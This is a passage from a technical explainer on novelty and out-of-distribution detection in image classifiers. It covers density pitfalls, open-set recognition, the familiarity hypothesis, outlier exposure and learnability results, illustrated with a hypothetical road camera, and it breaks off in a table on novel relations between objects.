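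An object's orientation causes errors even without clutter. *Objaverse* (2022) reports a test with three-dimensional computer models of objects, each pictured from 12 random directions against a plain background. The classifiers were versions of CLIP, a network that learns from web images and their captions. Their accuracy on random views was far below the share of objects they recognized from at least one view. An upside-down car still has all the parts of a car. Denzler, Rodner and colleagues, in *Beyond the closed-world assumption*, treat this case as a separate problem from a part the system has never seen, such as the first wheel it encounters.

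Recent networks score higher on ObjectNet. The network in *DINOv3* (2025) learns features from unlabelled images, and its developers then train a simple classifier on those features with ImageNet photographs. It scored 13 points higher on ObjectNet than its predecessor, DINOv2, and came close to the Perception Encoder, which learns from images and videos paired with text. However, *Perception Encoder* (2025) points out that researchers usually test on a reduced version of ObjectNet, which biases the results, and adds a test on all the classes.

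A change of place can raise a classifier's error rate more than a change of camera. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize types of business from pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with one camera system. The error rate changed little on pictures from earlier years or an older camera, but it roughly doubled on pictures from France. French storefronts look noticeably different, whereas the researchers found no obvious visual sign of the year or the camera. Where, when and how a picture was taken is therefore a poor guide to how novel it is for the classifier.

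### Drawings, toys and sculptures

People can recognize scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. To test classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues assembled ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's builders had been told to collect photographs and leave out drawings and paintings, so these images were new to networks trained on it. Online workers, then graduate students, checked that each image showed the right object.

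ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. First training it on about ten times as many labelled photographs reduced the error rate on renditions only to 62.8%. Combining two methods that distort training images in varied ways reduced it to 53.2% and barely changed the error rate on photographs. Adversarial training raised the error rate to 68.6% on renditions and 25.1% on photographs.

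Accuracy on renditions has improved since then, and in 2025 *DINOv3* reported a further gain of 10 points over DINOv2. Such gains may come partly from training on renditions, since a cartoon lighthouse is much less novel to a network trained on many cartoons. Hendrycks and colleagues had already noticed that a network first trained on a billion Instagram pictures did better, and pointed out that Instagram contains renditions while ImageNet excludes them.

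These experiments are also evidence against measuring novelty on a single scale of distance from the training data. Repainting the training photographs in the styles of artworks, so that networks rely less on texture, cut the error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 58.5%. But networks trained this way did consistently worse in BREEDS, where texture seems to help in recognizing new subtypes. None of the training methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tried on the storefronts helped much with those in France.

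### Is a novel image just an improbable one?

A more direct way to measure distance from training is to estimate how probable each image is. A generative model can learn a probability density $p(x)$ from the training images, and a detector can then flag images for which it is low:

$$s_{\text{density}}(x)=-\log p(x)$$

This works poorly as a definition of novelty, for reasons that a simple distribution makes clear. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate varies independently around 0 with a variance of 1. The density depends only on the distance from the centre, $\|x\|$:

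$$p(x)=(2\pi)^{-500}\,e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$$

The probability density is highest at the centre, but samples almost never fall there. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so the sum is close to 1,000 and the distance is close to $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$. The distance rarely differs from 31.6 by more than 2.

At a distance of 31.6, the density is lower than at the centre by a factor of $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$. Samples land there anyway because density is probability per unit of volume, and there is far more volume farther out. Moving from 15.8 to 31.6 lowers the density by a factor of about $10^{163}$ but multiplies the volume of a thin shell around the centre by $2^{999}$, or about $10^{301}$.

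A detector that flags low-density points would therefore rate the centre as the most ordinary point. For the same reason, a model of traffic photographs could give a blank grey frame a higher density than any real photograph.

Typicality is meant to solve this problem. A point is typical if it belongs to a region that contains most of the probability, whatever the density at that point. For the Gaussian, one can check whether a point's distance from the centre is close to 31.6. The centre fails because its distance is 0.

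Li and colleagues object that there is no special reason to check distance. The average of the 1,000 coordinates is just as predictable, since it stays close to 0, and by that measure the centre is perfectly typical. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is typical by distance, at exactly $\sqrt{1000}$, but its average is 1, about 32 standard deviations from the expected value. One could check both properties, but there are endlessly many others, and choosing among them means deciding which differences matter.

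### Density changes with the coordinates

The density of an image also depends on how one writes the image down. If $y$ is a new coordinate computed from $x$, the density becomes

$$p_Y(y)=p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

The extra factor accounts for stretching. Where the new scale spreads values out, the same probability covers a longer interval and the density falls.

Suppose a model uses only the average brightness of each road photograph, stored as a number $x$ from 0 to 1, and the density of $x$ is $0.5+x$. A dark photograph with $x=0.1$ has a density of 0.6 and a bright one with $x=0.9$ has a density of 1.4, so the dark one counts as more novel. But cameras store brightness on a curved scale, and the physical intensity of the light is roughly $y=x^2$. Since $dy/dx=2x$, the densities in terms of $y$ are $0.6/0.2=3$ for the dark photograph and $1.4/1.8\approx0.78$ for the bright one.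 Now the bright one counts as more novel, even though changing the scale doesn't change how common either photograph is.

Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate a different quantity, the probability that an image came from the novel source. By Bayes' rule, this probability rises with the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)}$$

Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, computing the ratio requires the density of novel images, which nobody knows in advance.

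### A worse model can be a better detector

Li and colleagues give an example in which each data point is a single number instead of an image. Ordinary data come from the Gaussian $N(0,1)$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel data come from $N(2,1)$. If a model has learned the ordinary data perfectly, its density peaks at 0 and falls equally in both directions, so it ranks points by their distance from 0.

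To find its AUROC, draw an ordinary value $X_0$ and a novel value $X_1$. The detector ranks them correctly if $|X_1|>|X_0|$, which is the same as

$$(X_1-X_0)(X_1+X_0)>0$$

The difference and the sum both have mean 2 and variance 2, and for Gaussians of equal variance they are independent. Each is positive with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)=\Phi(\sqrt2)\approx0.921$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard Gaussian below a value. The product is positive if both are positive or both are negative:

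$$\text{AUROC}=0.921^2+0.079^2\approx0.855$$

If the model's peak is far to the left of the ordinary data, the model fits that data badly, but its density falls steadily from left to right across all the data, so larger values always count as more novel. The detector is then correct whenever $X_1>X_0$, and its AUROC is 0.921. With the peak at only −1, the AUROC is already about 0.919. Li and colleagues state that the best position is infinitely far to the left, where the model fits the ordinary data infinitely badly.

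The accurate model does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score. If ordinary and novel points are equally common, a point at 2 is about 7 times as likely to be novel as ordinary, while a point at −2 is about 400 times as likely to be ordinary as novel. The ratio of the novel density to the ordinary density is $e^{2x-2}$, which rises with $x$, so no detector can do better here than ranking points by $x$.

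The wrong model detects novel data better here only because someone positioned it knowing where that data would lie. If the novel data came from $N(-2,1)$ instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the accurate model would still reach 0.855. Density can therefore be a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about the novel inputs. But the example shows that a better model of ordinary data isn't necessarily a better detector.

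Li and colleagues found the same conflict in three kinds of model trained on images or their features. The first was a Gaussian mixture, the model behind the Mahalanobis distance, which describes the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class. As they gradually replaced its estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary, the model fitted new ImageNet photographs steadily worse but got steadily better at detecting images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000.

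The second was a normalizing flow, a network that converts images into simple noise through reversible steps, so that the change-of-coordinates formula gives an exact density. They trained flows of several sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images, which show animals and vehicles. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, a better fit made detection worse.

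Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. Its error in removing noise gives an approximate measure of how improbable an image is. A model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, but it failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never been trained on them. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to what the models learn. Earlier research had shown that flows learn more about how neighbouring pixels vary together than about what the picture shows, and diffusion models seem to have the same weakness.

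These tests show that one can't choose a detector by how well a model fits the training images. They don't show that good generative models are always poor detectors, since each model was tested on only one or two outside collections and the iNaturalist result is evidence against it.

### The label set separates instances from classes

Li and colleagues also give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the photographs show dogs and half show cats, spread evenly over the breeds, each dog breed makes up 1 in 2,000 photographs and each cat breed 1 in 20. A model that learned these frequencies would treat every dog as 100 times less probable than every cat. That distinction is useless to someone who wants to detect horses. Li and colleagues suggest modelling only the categories "dog" and "cat" in that case, and add that the right level of detail depends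 on what the user means by novel.

Suppose two teams train classifiers on the same photographs of cats and dogs, one to answer "cat" or "dog" and the other to name the breed. Both classifiers then receive a photograph of a Dalmatian, a breed absent from the training set. The first should answer "dog", because the picture is a novel instance of a known class. For the second, the Dalmatian belongs to a novel class, so none of its labels is correct and it should reject the picture.

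Both teams have the same training images and the same new image, so any score computed from the images alone is also the same. The first team needs the Dalmatian accepted and the second needs it rejected, so any threshold on that score will be wrong for one of them. A better density model can't fix this, because the two cases differ only in their labels.

In BREEDS, a bear species reserved for testing is a novel instance when the answer is "bear", but it would be a novel class if the network had to give the original ImageNet label. To group the classes, Santurkar and colleagues started from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They found that it places umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings" and that its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats. They rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that each group looked coherent and classes at the same level were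 about equally specific. Denzler and colleagues list defining novelty within such hierarchies as an open problem in the field.

Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose definitions that leave room for this choice. Let $h(x)$ be the system's internal representation of an input, and let $s_k$ measure how far it lies from the training examples of class $k$. The novelty score is the smallest of these:

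$$s(x)=\min_k s_k(h(x))$$

The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean has this form. Under their definition, an input is a "novel instance" if its score reaches a threshold $\gamma$, so that the system can assign it a new class outside the label set. A "novel class" is one created for some of these instances.

Liu and colleagues call an input a "novel instance" only if it scores above the threshold, so an unseen example of a known class may not qualify. Another grey hatchback would score too low, but the kangaroo would qualify. A novel instance can also keep an old label. If a system has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens and is then shown a tiger, they call the tiger novel but allow the user to keep it in "animal". A high score makes a new class possible, but whether to create one depends on the application.

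They also separate novelty from rarity. A chief executive's salary is an outlier among a company's salaries, but it isn't novel to someone who already knows about it. Conversely, something ordinary can be novel to a particular system. Liu and colleagues describe a hotel robot that greets guests by name and so treats each guest as a class. Every new arrival is a novel class for this robot, but a robot that only counted people would treat the same arrival as another example of "person".

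### Similar in appearance or similar in meaning

An image can differ from the training set in how it looks or in what it shows. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat these as two separate axes, which they call perceptual and semantic similarity. Applied to the road camera, they give four cases:

| | Looks like the training images | Looks different |
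|---|---|---|
| **Shows a known class** | In-distribution: another grey hatchback | Shifted: a drawing of a car |
| **Shows an unknown class** | Near OOD: a motorcycle on the usual road | Far OOD: a close-up of a circuit board |

Mukhoti and colleagues measure the perceptual difference between two images by passing both through a standard pretrained network and comparing their features at several layers. This measure agrees with people's judgements of similarity better than a comparison of raw pixels does.

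Semantic difference is harder to measure because it depends on the classes. Mukhoti and colleagues use an ensemble, a group of $T$ classifiers with the same label set, and measure how much they disagree:

$$I(x)=H\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y\mid x)\Big)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\big(p_t(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_t(y\mid x)$ is the set of class probabilities from classifier $t$, and the entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. Suppose one classifier gives a picture a probability of 1 of showing a car, and another gives it a probability of 1 of showing a truck. Each has an entropy of 0, but their average is an even split with an entropy of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so $I(x)=0.69$. If both classifiers instead gave car and truck equal probability, every entropy would be 0.69 and $I(x)$ would be 0. $I(x)$ therefore measures disagreement between the classifiers rather than uncertainty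 they share.

Mukhoti and colleagues then trained image generators to produce two of the four cases. For shifted images, they rewarded changes in appearance that kept the ensemble's predictions in agreement. For near-OOD images, they rewarded a familiar appearance combined with disagreement among the predictions.

A separate ensemble still gave most of the shifted CIFAR-10 images their original labels, but shifted ImageNet images made classifiers overconfident. The probability one network assigned to its answers differed from its accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points on ordinary photographs, 5.4 on ImageNet-R and 26.2 on the generated images. A classifier's confidence can therefore do little to reveal its errors on novel instances.

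The generated near-OOD images were also hard for detectors. An ensemble of large networks separated ImageNet photographs from pictures of textures with an AUROC of 0.992, but from the generated images with an AUROC of only 0.886. But many of the generated images are scrambled patches of a familiar class, so they may be a poor stand-in for a real new class such as motorcycles. Mukhoti and colleagues reply that detectors rank in broadly the same order on the generated images as on collections of real images.

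The measure of meaning does depend on the label set. Classifiers that label images "cat" or "dog" would probably agree on the unseen Dalmatian, giving it a low score, which is correct because "dog" is one of their classes. Classifiers that label breeds might disagree about it, giving it a high score, which is also correct because the breed is new to them. But if they all labelled it as the same familiar spotted breed, the score would be low and the measure would miss the new class.

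## How can a classifier notice a class it was never taught?

The road camera was never trained on kangaroos, but it should withhold its label when one crosses the road. Its engineers can't photograph everything else that might appear, because nobody can list it all. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, the task of labelling inputs from known classes and rejecting those from unknown ones.

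They measure how open a problem is by counting classes:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes}+\text{target classes}}}$$

The target classes are those the system has to identify. If only the road camera's own four classes appear, the openness is 0. If eight unknown classes also appear, it is $1-\sqrt{8/16}\approx0.29$, and with 120 unknown classes it is 0.75.

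### The space far from the training data

An ordinary classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its classes, including regions that contain no training examples. Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from known examples open space. They argue that a system has no good basis for assigning a known label there and takes a risk whenever it does so. For a single class, let $f(x)$ be 1 where the system assigns the label and 0 elsewhere. The open-space risk is the share of the labelled region that lies in open space:

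$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $O$ is the labelled open space, and $S$ is a large ball that contains both $O$ and the training examples of the class.

Suppose the camera recognizes trucks by length alone. The trucks in its training set fill the range from 6 to 12 metres, and it labels everything longer than 5.5 metres "truck". Any length more than half a metre from a training truck counts as open space. If $S$ extends to 100 metres, the label covers 94.5 metres of the scale, of which 87.5 are open space, so the risk is 0.93. If $S$ extends to 1,000 metres, the risk is 0.99. If the engineers add an upper limit of 13 metres, the label covers 7.5 metres, of which only half a metre is open space, and the risk falls to 0.07. However, the camera will then reject an Australian road train, which is a truck with several trailers.

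Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as a balance between open-space risk and the error $R_E$ on training data:

$$\min_f\; R_O(f)+\lambda R_E(f)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the training errors count. Scheirer and colleagues' own method starts from a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a plane, and adds a second plane so that the class occupies a slab instead of everything on one side. The slab still extends without limit along the planes, so this reduces open space without eliminating it. The risk also depends on how one measures volume, which changes with the coordinates, as probability density does. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possibility.

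A classifier's confidence doesn't reveal that an input lies in open space. A linear model with two classes computes a total $z$ for each input and converts it into the probability of one class:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The total $z$ is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary between the classes. At $z=2$, the model is 88% confident. An input ten times as far from the boundary has $z=20$, and its probability is about two billionths below 1. The model is therefore most confident about the inputs farthest from the boundary, even if they resemble nothing in the training data. A confidence threshold can't exclude these inputs, because any input far enough from the boundary exceeds any threshold below 1.

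*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), by Bendale and Boult, argues that thresholding a deep network's softmax probability doesn't satisfy the formal definition of open-set recognition. They propose OpenMax, an extra layer that uses activations near the end of the network to estimate the probability that an input comes from an unknown class. In the 2016 conference version, they report a proof that OpenMax keeps open-space risk bounded. This bound helps only if inputs from unknown classes fall in open space. If the network computes nearly the same features for a kangaroo as for a pedestrian, the kangaroo is not in open space.

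### Uncertain labels and unusual features

Li and colleagues object that neither an uncertain label nor unusual features show that a class is new. To test this, they trained a small network to tell CIFAR-10's automobiles from its trucks, then showed it dogs. The network labelled the dogs as trucks, and its confidences overlapped entirely with those for real trucks, so no threshold on confidence alone could separate the dogs from the trucks.

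An image of a known class can also leave a classifier uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the 1,000 classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images from ImageNet-OOD, a test set of classes outside the 1,000. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The road camera's classifier could similarly give a photograph of a cyclist beside a parked car as high a novelty score as a photograph of a kangaroo.

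One study tested 14 networks, trained or adapted to recognize ImageNet's classes, on three outside collections: ImageNet-OOD, iNaturalist and textures. It measured FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The average was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the probabilities.

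Feature distances failed in a similar experiment. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but it had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

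A poor result like this could mean that the features lack the necessary information or that the distance uses them badly. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both ordinary and novel images. No real detector could be trained this way, because its designers don't know which novel images will arrive. Li and colleagues call the difference between the oracle's AUROC and 1 the irreducible error. Even the oracle couldn't clearly separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from the harder novel ones.

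The distance also made poor use of the available information. When Li and colleagues restricted it to the combinations of features that worked best for a given set of novel images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those combinations didn't work as well for other kinds of novelty. For one network, using the 32 best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images much worse. Engineers therefore need to know what kind of novelty to expect before they can choose which features to ignore.

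Scale reduced both problems slowly. The largest network tested was a version of DINOv2, which learned its features from a very large collection of images. On ImageNet-OOD, its FPR@95 was between 45% and 56%, depending on the logit-based score, compared with 77% to 82% for an ordinary ResNet-50. DINOv2's irreducible error was still above 5%. "Irreducible" is somewhat too strong, since the oracle was linear and used only one layer of features. A curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate images that the oracle could not. This reservation doesn't affect the gap between the oracle and the actual detectors, which remained large at every scale.

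### When a better classifier is a better detector

Despite these failures, classifiers that are more accurate on their known classes tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained three methods on standard benchmarks in which a network learns some classes of a dataset and must reject the others. Accuracy on the known classes had a 0.95 correlation with AUROC for the unknown ones. Part of this correlation probably reflects the datasets, because handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to reject.

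An experiment on ImageNet partly rules out that explanation, because all the networks had the same 1,000 known classes. Across networks of different designs, the correlation was 0.63 for unknown classes unlike the known ones and 0.88 for unknown classes similar to them. Among ResNets, it was at least 0.99.

Vaze and colleagues then used the connection to improve detection. They trained a simple network for longer, distorted its training images in more varied ways and softened its target labels so that it learned less extreme probabilities. On TinyImageNet, where the network is trained on 20 classes and must reject 180 others, this raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from a previously reported 0.577 to 0.827. The best published results from two specialized methods were 0.793 and 0.782. With improved training, one of these methods reached 0.825, so most of its apparent advantage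 came from comparison with a poorly trained baseline.

They also replaced the softmax probability with the largest logit:

$$s_{\text{MLS}}(x)=-\max_k f_k(x)$$

Like the energy score, this preserves the overall strength of the network's response. It raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet slightly, to 0.830, with larger gains on some other benchmarks.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it's right on 80% of the images to which it assigns a probability of 0.8, and likewise for every other probability. Better classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low probabilities should be more reliable warnings. But calibration applies to images whose correct label is in the label set. The camera's answer is wrong for every kangaroo, whatever probability it gives, and calibration on cars and trucks doesn't ensure that the probability will be low.

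Later studies found that the connection between accuracy and detection weakens or reverses in large tests. Wang and colleagues report that the two rose together on small datasets but were inversely related on large ones. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a nearly linear relationship up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 75%. Above that, networks with similar accuracy differed widely in detection, and their pretraining data mattered more.

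The best networks did much better because their developers had first trained them on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the classes ImageNet-OOD treats as unknown. Vaze and colleagues warn of the same problem with a vision transformer (a newer network design) that did unusually well in their tests. Such a network can usefully reject classes that its final label set leaves out, but it has already seen examples of them, so its score doesn't show how it would respond to something absent from all its training.

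### Missing features

These scores can work even if they don't measure novelty directly. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that they succeed mainly because familiar features are missing from an image, not because the network has recognized anything new in it.

A logit is a weighted sum of the network's features:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,h_j(x)$$

Suppose three of the road camera's features respond to wheels, windscreens and number plates, with weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 for the class "car". An ordinary car activates them at 3, 2 and 2, so its "car" logit is $6+3+2=11$. A kangaroo activates the wheel feature at 0.5 and the others not at all, so its "car" logit is 1. The kangaroo's fur and tail contribute nothing, because no feature responds to them. A detector that uses the largest logit flags the kangaroo if its logits for the other classes are also low.

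The linear model above gave its most confident answers far from the training data, but trained image networks often place unknown classes nearer the centre of their feature space than known ones. In one of Dietterich and Guyer's networks, trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features exceeded a threshold of 1 for images of those classes, compared with only about six for images of the other four.

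They then checked whether the missing activations concerned the object or the background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including bicycles, birds and trains, and held back seven others. They blurred the object in photographs of known classes and left the background sharp. A feature responds to the presence of something in the object if blurring lowers its activation, and to an absence if blurring raises it.

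One analysis of 857 photographs of unknown classes measured how far each type of feature lowered the largest logit below its average for the predicted class. In the photograph with the highest novelty score, "presence" features with positive weights lowered the logit by 6.2, "absence" features with negative weights lowered it by 1.1, and all other features together lowered it by less than 0.2. Across all the photographs, positively weighted presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

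Dietterich and Guyer also used the hypothesis to predict that the largest logit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance, because the logit counts only the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10, with six known and four unknown classes, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.883 and the distance had 0.597. With 1,000 unknown classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's, the scores were 0.732 and 0.515. Lee and colleagues had reported much better results for the distance, but they tested images from other datasets and combined features from several layers.

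If detectors respond to missing features, hiding part of a known object should cause false alarms. Blurring the known objects in the test photographs lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. A car half hidden behind a bus might therefore set off the road camera's detector.

The remaining prediction was that a network would detect unknown classes better if it learned more features. Dietterich and Guyer picked 10 known and 10 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, then trained one network on the 10 known classes alone and another on these plus the 80 left over. Although they ignored the 80 extra classes when computing novelty scores, the AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886. This suggests training the road camera's classifier on labelled buses, horses and prams as well, even if it never has to report them. However, the familiarity hypothesis isn't the only possible explanation. The extra classes may also make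 the network a better classifier, and the findings of Vaze and colleagues suggest that better classifiers are better at detecting unknown classes.

A detector that detects novelty by the absence of familiar features can miss a new object when a familiar one is in the same picture. If a photograph shows both a car and a kangaroo, the car activates the familiar features and the largest logit is high, so the detector misses the kangaroo. Dietterich and Guyer recommend finding each object in the picture and scoring it separately. This works only if the object finder also finds unfamiliar objects. They suggest research on detectors of generic "interesting image content", which could flag a region that clearly contains something but activates few learned features.

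### Adding an "other" class

A more direct remedy is to give the classifier a fifth label, "other", and train it on pictures of other things. Li and colleagues tested this with a network that learned two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and a third class of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A camera whose "other" class consisted of traffic cones and litter bins might likewise fail on a kangaroo.

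Outlier exposure, a related method, adds no label. It trains the network to give every known class the same probability when it sees an image from a set of outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[L(f(x'),u)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the uniform distribution over the classes, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of the outliers. For the road camera, $u$ would give each label a probability of one quarter. Wang and colleagues found that this method scored close to the maximum on the small OOD benchmarks but performed poorly on large ones. They attribute the earlier success largely to overlap between the training and test outliers. They found it hard to collect outliers that represent everything a large-scale classifier might encounter.

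Outlier exposure can also make the classifier worse at its main task. In a test by Li and colleagues, it helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most unknown classes, but cut the network's accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that were photographed or degraded in unfamiliar ways. The training had made the network uncertain about a wide range of unusual images, including some it should have labelled.

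Combining existing scores helps only in some cases. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability on a common scale and added them. The sum was better for some networks on textures but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. If a network gives a dog the same features as a cat, it also gives them the same logits, so neither score can separate them.

A detector can treat disagreement among an ensemble's members as a sign of novelty. The members can disagree because the training data leave several solutions open. As the data grow, fewer solutions remain and the members disagree less, even about classes the data never included. Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They estimated the range of final-layer weights compatible with the training data and used the resulting uncertainty to detect other classes.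 More training data narrowed the range, and detection got worse until it was close to a single network's.

That experiment varied only the last layer. Separately trained networks can learn different features, so an ensemble of them might retain useful disagreement for longer. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from an ensemble whose members share a representation, and argue that the members need to explore different representations.

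### New classes that resemble old ones

Unknown classes are hardest to detect when they resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one. A motorcycle has wheels, handlebars and a rider, so it would activate many of the road camera's features for "bicycle".

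Vaze and colleagues built a benchmark to measure the effect. For ImageNet, they chose unknown classes by their distance from the known ones in a tree of word meanings. For birds, they used labelled attributes such as the shape of the bill and the colour of the breast. A species is hard if it shares many attributes with a species in the training set. Using the largest logit, their networks had the following AUROCs:

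| Known classes | Dissimilar unknown classes | Similar unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| 50 aircraft types | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.787 | 0.728 |

The similarity of unknown classes to known ones matters much more than the number of unknown classes. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000, the AUROC fell by only about 0.6 percentage points. Choosing unknown classes similar to the known ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points. Openness depends only on the number of classes, so it is a poor measure of difficulty. Average performance can also hide poor results on some classes. *GHOST*, which models the features of each class with a separate Gaussian, reports that open-set performance varies dramatically from one class to another.

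Narrow training data add a failure that at first seems strange. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, report that networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at the usual threshold, although a digit looks nothing like a scan. They explain this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $x_d$ stand for the features that identify the type of image, such as "this is an X-ray", and $z$ for the network's internal representation. If every training image is an X-ray, $x_d$ doesn't help to tell one disease from another. A network that keeps only what its task requires will discard it, so that

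$$I(x_d;z)=0$$

and the representation reveals nothing about whether a new image is an X-ray. They prove this for ideal compression. Real networks compress less completely, and for these they argue that a representation which retains only a little of this information still gives unreliable detection.

Features from broad pretraining avoid this loss. Yang, Kar and colleagues used a pretrained network without further training and measured each image's distance to its nearest neighbours in the training set. The FPR@95 was 0.9% for images from outside the domain, but 79.7% for new classes within it. They therefore propose using the pretrained features to reject images from the wrong domain, and a network trained on the known classes to judge the rest. This would stop the road camera from labelling an X-ray "truck". It would help less with the kangaroo, which appears in an ordinary road scene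 and so is left to the weaker second stage.

*Semantic Novelty Detection via Relational Reasoning* (Cappio Borlino, Bucci and Tommasi, 2022) trains a network to compare two ImageNet photographs and output 1 if they show the same class and 0 otherwise. To test a new image, the network compares it with the average features of each known class, then applies softmax to the similarity scores. With four known classes, a photograph that scores 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for the other three has a highest softmax value of 0.43. A kangaroo that scores 0.1 for all four has a highest value of 0.25, so a detector can flag it. The network needs no further training on the camera's own classes, but it still relies on what it learned from ImageNet about which images belong together.

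### Learning from known classes alone

These methods all assume something about how unknown classes differ from known ones. Learning theorists have studied whether a detector could work without such an assumption. A task is learnable in the standard sense, called probably approximately correct (PAC), if an algorithm with enough examples will very likely come close to the best possible result. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, then use it to prove that detection is unlearnable in several scenarios. They add that some conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice, so the results don't rule out every useful detector.

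Suppose a system must reject invalid permit numbers after seeing only valid ones. There are 200,000 possible numbers, and an official has chosen 100,000 of them at random to be valid. After 1,000 examples, the system has seen at most 1% of the valid numbers. Any other number is about as likely to be valid as invalid, so no detector's expected AUROC can exceed about 0.505. After 500,000 random examples, the system would have seen more than 99% of the valid numbers, and it could reject any number it hadn't seen with little risk of error.

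If there were ten times as many permit numbers, the system would need about ten times as many examples. Some number of examples is enough for each version of the problem, but no single number is enough for all of them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) draws this kind of distinction between uniform learnability, which requires one sample size for all cases, and non-uniform learnability, which lets it vary. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. For the cases in which detection is learnable, the paper provides algorithms and calculates how many examples they need.

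An assumption can reduce that number greatly. If the system's designers knew that the valid permits were either all the even numbers or all the odd ones, they could tell which from a single example. Designers of image detectors make a similar but less certain assumption that an unknown class will lack the features the network has learned to associate with the known ones.

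## What if every object is known but the relation between them is new?

An image of an unknown class often lacks features that a network associates with its known classes, and a detector can measure that absence. In a photograph of a truck with a traffic light lying in the back, only the relation between the objects is new. The photograph can activate the network's features for trucks and traffic lights as strongly as ordinary photographs do, leaving no missing features for the detector to measure.

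One can define a novel relation by comparing how common the parts are with how common the combination is. Let $a$ and $b$ be two objects and $r$ a relation, such as "on" or "beside". Each part is common in training, but the triple is absent or far rarer than the parts would suggest:

$$p(a,r,b)\ll p(a)\,p(r)\,p(b)$$

The right-hand side is the probability the triple would have if objects and relations combined at random. They don't, so this is only a starting point, and a better model of which objects and relations usually occur together gives a better estimate.

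The road camera could meet several forms of novel relation, and a detector has to record something different for each:

| Form | Example | What the detector has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairing | A traffic light on a truck | Which objects stand in which relation |
| Wrong count | Sixty bicycles at a junction that never had more than ten | The number of objects of each type |
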